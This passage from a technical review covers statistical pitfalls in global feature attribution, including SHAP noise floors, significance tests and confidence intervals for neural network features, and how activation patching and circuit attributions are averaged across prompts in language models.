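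Other critics use a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews cases, some with differentiable models, in which SHAP assigns nonzero scores to irrelevant features or zero scores to relevant ones. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) gives an example in which two features have SHAP scores near zero but clearly higher logic-based scores. These examples concern single predictions, so they do not rule out guarantees based on many inputs.

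Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to solve it, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. To decide whether to discard a feature, an analyst can train a second model to reproduce the first model's outputs from the other features, then measure its error on held-out real data. A small error is direct evidence that the feature is safe to discard for inputs like those in the held-out data, but a large error is less conclusive because the second model may have been poorly trained.

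## How much of a global score is estimation error?

A global score computed from data differs from its exact value for four main reasons. The analyst explains a limited number of inputs, compares them with a limited number of baselines, and often estimates each local attribution by sampling. The trained model is also an estimate and would change with new training data or a new random start.

In the running example, f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4, the exact mean absolute SHAP values of x1 and x2 are 0.80 and 0.97. Estimating them by explaining 1,000 random inputs gives standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.03. Using a background of 100 random rows adds an error of about 0.05 to the estimate for x2, and explaining more inputs does not reduce this error.

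Sampling within each attribution pushes scores upwards, because squaring a noisy estimate adds the variance of the noise to the result. For expected gradients computed from a limited number of random draws, the scores are:

| Mean squared attribution | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Five draws per input | 1.20 | 3.20 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100 draws per input | 1.01 | 2.06 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

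With five draws, Captum's default, the scores of x3 and x4 nearly double. Explaining more inputs would make these scores more precise but no less inflated. The analyst can remove the excess by computing two independent estimates for each input and multiplying them instead of squaring one, because independent errors cancel in the average product.

A feature that the model does not use still scores exactly 0 here, since its slope is 0 at every point. But a trained model usually depends at least slightly on an irrelevant feature.

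### The noise floor of absolute averages

Noise inflates every average of absolute values, just as it inflates the expected absolute Hessian. If a feature has no real effect and its estimated local values are normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the mean absolute value is again about 0.80s, which is the score's noise floor. With 10,000 independent local values, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79s to 0.81s. This interval excludes zero even though the true effect is zero, so excluding zero is not evidence that the feature matters.

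The bias is largest for weak effects. If the true local value is s at every input, the mean absolute estimate is 1.17s, and if the true value is 2s, the mean absolute estimate is 2.02s. Strong features therefore get nearly correct scores, while features near a cut-off look more important than they are. The mean square has a bias of s² whatever the true effect.

Signed averages have no such floor, because errors that are zero on average do not bias them. For slopes, the analyst can therefore use the signed average to test direction. This does not work for SHAP values, whose signed averages are zero for every feature when the background matches the explained data. To judge an absolute or squared score, the analyst needs to know what score an irrelevant feature would receive.

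### Testing the mean squared slope

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, derive that reference distribution mathematically. Their statistic is a weighted average of squared slopes:

λj = ∫ (∂f/∂xj)² dμ(x)

The analyst chooses the weights μ, and weighting by the data distribution makes λj the mean squared slope. The null hypothesis is that λj = 0 for the true regression function, which is the mean outcome at each combination of feature values. The analyst computes the statistic from a trained network and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic is too large.

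The theory covers networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose number grows with the sample size at a limited rate. The true function must be smooth, the features must have a positive density throughout a box, and training must come close to the best possible fit. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic for d features then shrinks roughly in proportion to

(log n / n)^((d + 1)/(2d + 1))

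With eight features, quadrupling the data roughly halves the noise floor. The limiting distribution depends on an unknown bound on the size of the true function and its derivatives. Horel and Giesecke estimate this bound by adding pure noise features to the training data and using the largest score among those features.

In 250 simulated datasets of 100,000 rows each, the outcome depended on seven features through squares, products and other terms, while an eighth feature was irrelevant. The test detected all seven relevant features every time, including one that entered linearly with a coefficient of only 0.1. A t-test in a linear regression reliably detected only that linear feature.

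False positives depended on how Horel and Giesecke approximated the limiting distribution. At the 5% level, the irrelevant feature was significant in 35% of datasets with one approximation and in none with the other. A well-calibrated test would reject in about 5% of datasets, so the second version is too conservative, although Horel and Giesecke call its result perfect. When some features were correlated, it rejected in 0.4% of datasets. The irrelevant feature was still independent of all the others in that experiment, so the hardest case was not tested.

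On 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, 64 of 68 features were significant under the test. The statistic was 1.64 for the last sale price and 0.057 for the floor area, which ranked tenth. In a dataset this large, significance rules out few features, and the size of the score is more informative.

Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, obtain the reference distribution by retraining:

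1. Train a network and compute the mean squared slope of the feature.
2. Shuffle the feature's column, train a new network and compute the score again.
3. Repeat step 2 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores above the original one.

Each retrained network has its own spurious slopes, so the comparison accounts for the noise floor. The comparison also doesn't require a formula for the limiting distribution, but 500 shuffles for each of 20 features require 10,000 training runs.

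A companion test checks whether the slopes vary more than they would if the feature had a linear effect. In data on 544 teenagers, the two tests showed that headache was associated with a total symptom score (p < 0.001) and gave no evidence that the association was nonlinear (p = 0.64). Both results are plausible because headache is one of the items in that score.

The permutation test gives more false positives when features are correlated. With 500 rows and a 5% significance level, the false-positive rate was 5% for independent features, 9% when the average absolute correlation was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60. Shuffling a feature makes it independent of the others, which probably makes it easier for the retrained networks to learn that it is irrelevant. This is harder for the original network, which is trained on the correlated data, so its spurious slopes are larger than those in the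 reference distribution.

A Bayesian alternative avoids both the formula and the retraining. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, fit a network with a probability distribution over its weights, so each draw of the weights gives a value of the chosen score. The evidence for the null hypothesis, a score of zero, is 1 minus the probability of all values more plausible than zero.

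The mean squared slope is poorly suited to this approach because it can't be negative, so nearly all draws are above zero even for an irrelevant feature. Liu and colleagues instead test the signed slope at each input and take a quantile of the results, such as the median. With the median, a feature that matters for only 40% of inputs could count as insignificant. In a noisier version of Horel and Giesecke's simulation, the method separated the irrelevant feature from the other seven. The accuracy of the uncertainty estimates is limited by the approximation of the weights' distribution, which treats the weights as independent.

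### Confidence intervals for SHAP scores

A test answers whether a score is above zero, while a confidence interval also shows how large it might be. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct intervals for

θp = E[|φj(X)|^p]

This is the mean absolute SHAP value for p = 1 and the mean squared SHAP value for p = 2. Here φj is the interventional SHAP value of the true regression function, so the interval describes the population relationship rather than one trained model.

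Training a model and averaging its squared SHAP values is too sensitive to the model's errors. Let φ be the true SHAP value at an input and φ + e the estimate. The squared estimate is φ² + 2φe + e², and the middle term usually shrinks too slowly as the sample grows. The remedy adds correction terms. For p = 2, the contribution of a pair of rows (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) is

φ̂(X)² + 2·φ̂(X)·(ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)) + α(X′)·(Y′ − μ̂(X′))

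Here φ̂ is the estimated SHAP value, μ̂ is the fitted outcome model, and ψ is the SHAP value of X against the single baseline X′, computed from μ̂. The last term corrects ψ using the outcome model's errors. Its weight α depends on how common each input is among SHAP's mixed inputs compared with the real data. The estimator averages the contributions over all pairs of rows.

If ψ is correct on average, the first two terms average φ² − e², so the correction removes the error 2φe. With a true value of 1 and an estimate of 1.2, the plain square is 1.44 and the corrected one is 0.96. The remaining error matters most when φ is near zero. If φ = 0, the correction only changes the error from e² to −e². For the theory to hold, the typical size of e must therefore shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

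The mean absolute value is harder to correct because |φ| has no derivative at zero, so the correction is undefined there. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ|·tanh(β·|φ|), which is close to |φ| except near zero. In the running example, β = 10 lowers the score of x1 by only about 0.003. A larger β reduces this gap but bends the function more sharply, which magnifies the effect of errors in φ̂. If the SHAP values have a bounded density near zero, β must grow faster than n^(1/4) and more slowly than n^(1/2), and e must shrink faster than roughly n^(−3/8).

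The method allows a feature to be irrelevant for some people, but if the feature is irrelevant for everyone, the leading source of variation disappears and the normal approximation fails. For that case, Whitehouse and colleagues set a minimum for the estimated variance, which makes the interval valid but wider than necessary. (Their formula takes the smaller of the estimate and the minimum, although the argument requires the larger.) With 10,000 rows and a minimum variance of 1, the interval extends 0.02 on either side of the estimate, so a score of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from zero.

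The theory also assumes that SHAP's mixed inputs could occur in the real data. It therefore doesn't cover exact duplicate columns or one-hot columns, where some mixtures are impossible.

The experiments test how well a network can learn the SHAP values of one feature, but not whether the intervals contain the true score. With 20,000 rows, the mean squared error was 0.141 for the corrected method and 0.288 for an uncorrected one. Part of this difference arises because the corrected method used all the rows to train both of its networks, while the uncorrected one split them. An error of 0.141 may still be too large for the intervals, because it would lower the corrected mean square by about 0.14, while the random error of the score is some multiple of 1/√20,000 ≈ 0.007.

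### Intervals for one fixed model

An auditor may only want to know how one existing model behaves. For this case, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides intervals for a version of SAGE that uses conditional expectations and replaces the true outcome with the model's own output. The resulting scores are Shapley effects.

The calculation needs the expected output given any set of known features. Gnasso fits a statistical model of the dependence between features, draws the unknown features from it 20 times and averages the outputs. Squaring the difference between the actual output and this noisy average produces an upward bias. In the final scores, it multiplies every Shapley effect by 1 + 1/20, an excess of 5%. The estimator avoids it by splitting the draws into two halves and multiplying the two differences:

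(f(x) − average of the first half)·(f(x) − average of the second half)

The global score is the mean of the local values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. In a simulation with a linear model, five independent features and 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true scores in 91% to 96% of 100 repetitions. The theory does not cover features with a true score of zero, because their local values do not vary, but a separate simulation gave a false-positive rate of 5% for such a feature.

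Coverage fell to 73% and 68% for two features with a correlation of 0.9. More data did not solve the problem, because the formula underestimated how much the scores varied. Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group or estimating the variance by bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled rows. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when the assumed form of dependence between two features was wrong.

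For their φ-Table, Kim and colleagues take the features with the largest mean absolute SHAP values, standardise them and the model's output, and fit a linear regression of the output on those features. Each row lists a feature's SHAP score and its regression coefficient, which gives the direction of the effect, with a confidence interval. The table also reports how closely the regression fits the model's output and how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the explained rows.

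For the running example with two selected features and 1,000 rows, the table would contain:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Coefficient | 95% interval, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| x1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The intervals apply only to the coefficients, so the SHAP scores that determine the selection have no stated uncertainty. The intervals are also computed as if the analyst had chosen the selected features in advance.

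Kim and colleagues tested the intervals on random forests trained on seven datasets with artificial outcomes. The target was the coefficient that the same forest and selected features would give on the full dataset. Average coverage ranged from 75% on California housing data to 100% on building energy efficiency data. It was 99% on power plant data, even though the linear fit explained only 7% of the variance in the forest's output, so an interval can be accurate for a coefficient that describes little of the model's behavior.

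### How much of the error comes from the model?

An interval for a fixed model can leave out most of the uncertainty about the true relationship. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) measures this for partial dependence and ALE curves. It splits a curve's error into bias, model variance (from training on a different sample) and estimation variance (from averaging over a limited number of rows).

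For partial dependence, the estimation variance is the variance of the individual curves divided by the number of rows. After centring, it is zero for a feature without interactions. In the running example, one row is therefore enough to recover the centred curve for x2. The true curve for x3 is flat, but its estimated slope has a standard error of 0.10 with 100 rows. ALE estimates the slope in each interval using only the rows in that interval. With 1,000 rows and 20 intervals, the slope for x3 has a standard error of 0.14 in each interval, compared with 0.03 for partial dependence, which uses all the rows.

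Heiß and colleagues compared three ways to choose the rows: the training data, a validation set with 20% of the data, and five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation averages the curves of five models, with each curve computed on the rows left out of that model's training. The table gives the results for a well-tuned XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees) with 1,250 rows and a feature that takes part in an interaction.

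| Curve | Rows used | Total variance | Share due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Training | 0.0217 | 96% |
| Partial dependence | Validation | 0.0280 | 86% |
| Partial dependence | Cross-validation | 0.0190 | 96% |
| ALE | Training | 0.0337 | 68% |
| ALE | Validation | 0.0937 | 21% |
| ALE | Cross-validation | 0.0299 | 49% |

A standard error that treats the model as fixed would be about five times too small for the partial dependence curve on training data. The shares apply to curves and may differ for SHAP scores.

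Using the training data caused little extra bias, even for models that overfitted. Heiß and colleagues therefore consider training data safe to use and often preferable to a small validation set. Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models. For an overfitted XGBoost model, it reduced the variance of the same partial dependence curve from 0.086 to 0.046.

The methods in this section differ in whether they allow for a change of model:

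| Method | What the result describes | Does the uncertainty include retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Horel and Giesecke | The true function | New training data, but not differences between imperfect training runs |
| Mandel and Barnett | The association between feature and outcome | Yes, through a new network for every shuffle |
| Liu and colleagues | The true function | Only approximately, through the distribution over weights |
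| Whitehouse and colleagues | The true function | New training data, if the fitted models are accurate enough |
| Gnasso | One model | No |
| φ-Table | One model and one set of selected features | No |

If an interval does not account for retraining, the analyst can train the model on several resampled datasets and report how much the score varies. Retraining does not reveal errors that all the models share. In one simulation by Heiß and colleagues, two features had a correlation of 0.9, and partial dependence required predictions for combinations that rarely occurred. Bias accounted for about 96% of the mean squared error of a well-tuned XGBoost model's partial dependence curve on validation data. Increasing the sample from 1,250 to 10,000 rows reduced the bias only from 0.54 to 0.42.

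## How are attributions averaged for features inside language models?

The features in a global score can also be parts of the model itself. Cui and colleagues scored interactions between a network's hidden units, and researchers who study language models average the effects of internal components in much the same way. The local value is one component's effect on the output, or on another component, for one prompt (an input text). Researchers average these values over many prompts, and often also over tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes.

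### Replacing one activation at a time

Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation, the value it computes, with its activation on another prompt. The component can be a neuron or an attention head, which moves information between tokens. Suppose a model has to complete the clean prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". The analyst also runs the model on a noise prompt, which has a different answer and serves as a baseline. The analyst then copies one head's activation from the noise run into the clean run and records how much the probability of "Jessica" changes.

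Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They study a cheaper method, attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a slope:

exact effect I = metric after the replacement − metric before it

linear estimate Î = (noise activation − clean activation) · slope of the metric at the clean activation

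Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once.

In the running example, f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4, treat the four features as internal activations and f as the metric. Let the clean activations be (2, −1, 1, −2) and the noise activations (1, 0, 2, 1). Replacing the clean x2 with its noise value changes x2² from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1. The slope of f with respect to x2 is −2 at the clean activations, and x2 rises by 1, so the linear estimate is −2. The estimate is exact for each of the other three activations because f is linear in each of them.

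### Cancellation across prompts

If the clean and noise activations are independent draws from the standard normal population, the averages over all pairs are:

| Average effect | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed, linear estimate | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute, exact | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Absolute, linear estimate | 1.13 | 2.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

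The exact signed averages are zero because replacing one independent activation with another draw leaves the distribution of activations unchanged, so the −2 for x2 is entirely approximation error. Researchers usually choose noise prompts with a different correct answer, so replacing a helpful component tends to lower the metric. The signed average is then informative, as it is when SHAP explains one group against another.

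Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as |mean of I|, where I is its exact effect on a prompt, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. But they rank components by the mean of |Î|, where Î is the linear estimate of I. They take absolute values before averaging because small estimation errors matter more after cancellation. Suppose a component's exact effects on two prompts are 4 and −3, and the linear estimates are 3.5 and −3.5. The contribution is 0.5, but the signed average of the estimates is 0, so ranking by that average would miss the component. The mean absolute estimate is 3.5.

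They then check the highest-ranked components with exact patching. A component ranked too high only adds an extra check, but one ranked too low to be checked is missed. They measure cancellation as one minus the ratio of the signed average to the absolute average. They report frequent cancellation across prompts like the one about Michael and Jessica, but did not test how much their absolute ranking helps.

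The check returns to the original definition, so a component with effects of 4 and −4 ranks high but then receives a contribution of 0. Kramár and colleagues also saw a few components that responded to only one name. Averaging over prompts with many names makes such components look unimportant.

Other methods keep the signs of effects for longer. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network to express a model's activations as a combination of learned directions called sparse features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) estimates each feature's effect with integrated gradients. For ordinary text, it sums a feature's effects over the tokens of each example, averages over examples with the signs kept, and selects features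 whose average is large in absolute value. A feature that raises the metric by 0.3 at one token and lowers it by 0.3 at another therefore scores 0 for that example. For sentences built from a template, where each position has a consistent role, it keeps the positions separate, so effects at different positions don't cancel. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses signed sums over tokens, for attribution patching.

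### Cancellation within one prompt

Taking absolute values for each prompt cannot recover an effect that has cancelled inside the model. A component can influence the output directly and through later layers, and these two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, for a total of 1. If the linear approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 25%, the estimated total is 5 − 5 = 0.

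Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which recomputes the estimate once per layer with the gradient through that layer blocked. It then averages the absolute values. Suppose the model has ten layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5, and blocking any other gives 0. After a small rescaling, the average is 5/9, or about 0.56. This is no longer zero, but it is still below the true effect.

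They highlight three neurons that GradDrop recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because paths that cancel for one prompt pair often do not cancel for another.

A newer remedy uses second derivatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion to the linear estimate:

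corrected estimate = Î + ½·δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian of the metric with respect to that activation. For x2 in the running example, the correction is ½·2·1² = 1, which turns −2 into the exact effect of −1. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by |Î| to find unreliable estimates. This ratio is 0.5 here, but it becomes very large when opposing paths bring Î close to zero, so it can also flag this kind of false negative.

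The Hessian has to cover the whole network after the component. That network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the full correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients would have needed about 25 days of GPU time per task on a model that size. The correction improves the local values, but the analyst still has to decide how to average them.

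### Signed and absolute rankings select different circuits

A circuit is a set of a model's components and connections (edges) that should reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures a circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the performance with every component disabled and 1 is that of the full model. It summarises the results for circuits of increasing size as their average faithfulness, called the performance ratio, and the average gap between their faithfulness and 1, called the model distance. The benchmark ranks edges by their average attribution for the performance ratio and by the absolute value of that average for the model distance.

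The signed and absolute rankings can select different edges. Suppose three edges contribute 3, 2 and −4 to the performance, so the full model scores 1. If we keep two edges, the signed ranking selects 3 and 2, for a faithfulness of 5, while the absolute ranking selects −4 and 3, for a faithfulness of −1, which is closer to the full model's score. If we keep only one edge, the signed ranking is closer, scoring 3 while the absolute ranking scores −4.

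Real circuits show the same excess. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's signed ranking reached an average faithfulness of 2.93 for GPT-2 on the task of naming the person who receives the drink. These circuits outperform the full model because they leave out edges that work against the correct answer, so they identify what helps the model but do not reproduce its behaviour.

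Nikankin and colleagues found that the absolute ranking can select too many negative edges. They tried reserving a minimum share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores. The table shows the model distance on validation data, where lower is better:

| Task | Model | Absolute ranking | With a minimum share of positive edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | GPT-2 | 0.0411 | 0.0221 |
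| Naming the recipient | Qwen-2.5 | 0.0254 | 0.0217 |
| Naming the recipient | Gemma-2 | 0.0564 | 0.0606 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Qwen-2.5 | 0.1403 | 0.1484 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Gemma-2 | 0.1234 | 0.1058 |
| Easy science questions | Gemma-2 | 0.0417 | 0.0548 |

The change nearly halved the distance for GPT-2 but made three of the six results worse. On test data, when combined with a better method for assembling the circuit, it helped in four of six cases, by less than 5% each time. Both rankings start from the signed average over prompts, so the experiment did not test a mean absolute value, which would keep edges whose effects cancel between prompts.

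*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes the model distance itself, because a method that correctly identifies strongly negative edges will include them early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens its score. In the three-edge example, selecting the −4 edge first gives the largest possible distance, even though that edge has the largest effect.

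### How stable are the averages?

The sign of an average can depend on which prompts are sampled. When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on 10 samples, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 had both positive and negative averages. Keeping only edges with a consistent sign raised the performance ratio in all six validation cases. But it also increased the model distance for Qwen-2.5 on the first task from 0.0254 to 0.2849, so the filter is better suited to finding helpful edges than to reproducing the model.

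Their confidence intervals are also too narrow. The standard deviation across resampled datasets already estimates the standard error of the average, but they divide it by the square root of the number of resamples. With 10 resamples, the intervals are about a third of the proper width.

The sign of an edge's average effect can be reliable even when the effect is inconsistent across prompts. If the effect is 3 on 60% of prompts and −3 on the rest, the average is 0.6. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that average is about 0.09, so its sign is almost certain even though r is only 0.2.

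Much of the variation in attributions between prompts reflects real differences in the effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact effects for every edge in GPT-2 and found that they varied widely between similar prompts. The linear approximations added noise, and resampling the prompts led to very different circuits. They recommend reporting how much a circuit changes under resampling.

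However, different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using prompts with common or rare tokens. The circuits contained different edges but worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most kinds of prompt recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. As with duplicated input features, an edge can score low because another edge does the same job.

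*Circuit-Diff* (2026) deals with variation by asking for the same fact in several phrasings. It discards features that move in different directions across phrasings, then combines the remaining scores Φ with a power mean:

global score = (average of Φ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 2, this average is the root mean square, which gives more weight to a strong response to any one phrasing, while ρ = ½ gives more weight to features that recur across phrasings. For example, a feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings averages 1 with either value of ρ. A feature that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the other three averages 2 with ρ = 2 and 0.25 with ρ = ½.

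The sign filter becomes stricter as phrasings are added. If noise has an independent 5% chance of reversing a feature's direction on each phrasing, the filter discards the feature about 40% of the time with ten phrasings.

### Global weights between learned features

The same questions arise for the effect of one internal feature on another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train sparse features to replace a language model's layers of neurons. Each feature reads from a stream of information that runs through the model, then writes to that stream in later layers. The virtual weight Vij from feature i to feature j is the inner product of the direction j reads and the sum of the directions i writes before j reads. It is the same for every prompt. When i has activation ai, it directly contributes Vij·ai to j.

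Virtual weights are misleading on their own because millions of features share the residual stream. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect when the model processes real text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest weights led to features with no clear connection to games.

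Their remedy is to average the contributions over data. The expected residual attribution (ERA) counts a contribution only where the target feature j is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to places where the target is strongly active, since weak activations often have mixed meanings:

ERA = E[1{aj > 0}·ai]·Vij

TWERA = (E[aj·ai]/E[aj])·Vij

The term 1{aj > 0} is 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a target has activations 0, 1, 3 and 0 at four tokens, and four other features feed into it:

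| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activations at the four tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0, 2, 4, 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| C | −3 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0, 10, 20, 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

For B, the contributions at the second and third tokens are 1 and 2. ERA divides their sum by the number of tokens, 4, which gives 0.75. TWERA weights them by the target's activations, 1 and 3, which gives (1·1 + 3·2)/4 = 1.75.

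Positive and negative contributions cannot cancel in these averages, because activations are never negative and every direct contribution from i to j therefore has the sign of Vij. So r = 1 whenever the average is not zero. The averages lose information because of which tokens they include. Feature A has a large weight but is never active with the target, so both scores remove it, as intended. But they also remove C, even though C may be what makes the target inactive at the fourth token. Averaging over all tokens would restore C, with a score of −1.5, but also A, with a score of 0.5.

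Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that co-activation misses inhibition of this kind. Such inhibition can matter a great deal. In one model, for example, features for familiar people and topics suppress features that make the model decline to answer. As one feature suppresses another more completely, the two are active together less often, and both scores get closer to zero.

They also found that many tiny virtual weights, like D's, have high TWERA scores, which shows that the activation statistics do more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA therefore depends on the dataset that supplies those statistics, though this is true of any average over data.

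Both scores cover only direct contributions and omit those that attention heads carry from one token to another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later developed a way to explain which tokens attention heads attend to in terms of pairs of features, and added this information to the graphs that show how a model processes a prompt.

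Another way to avoid interference is to study a narrow task and use the virtual weights without averaging. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems with numbers up to 99. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. This method can keep inhibitory weights, but a connection between two addition features may still be interference if the features respond to different problems.
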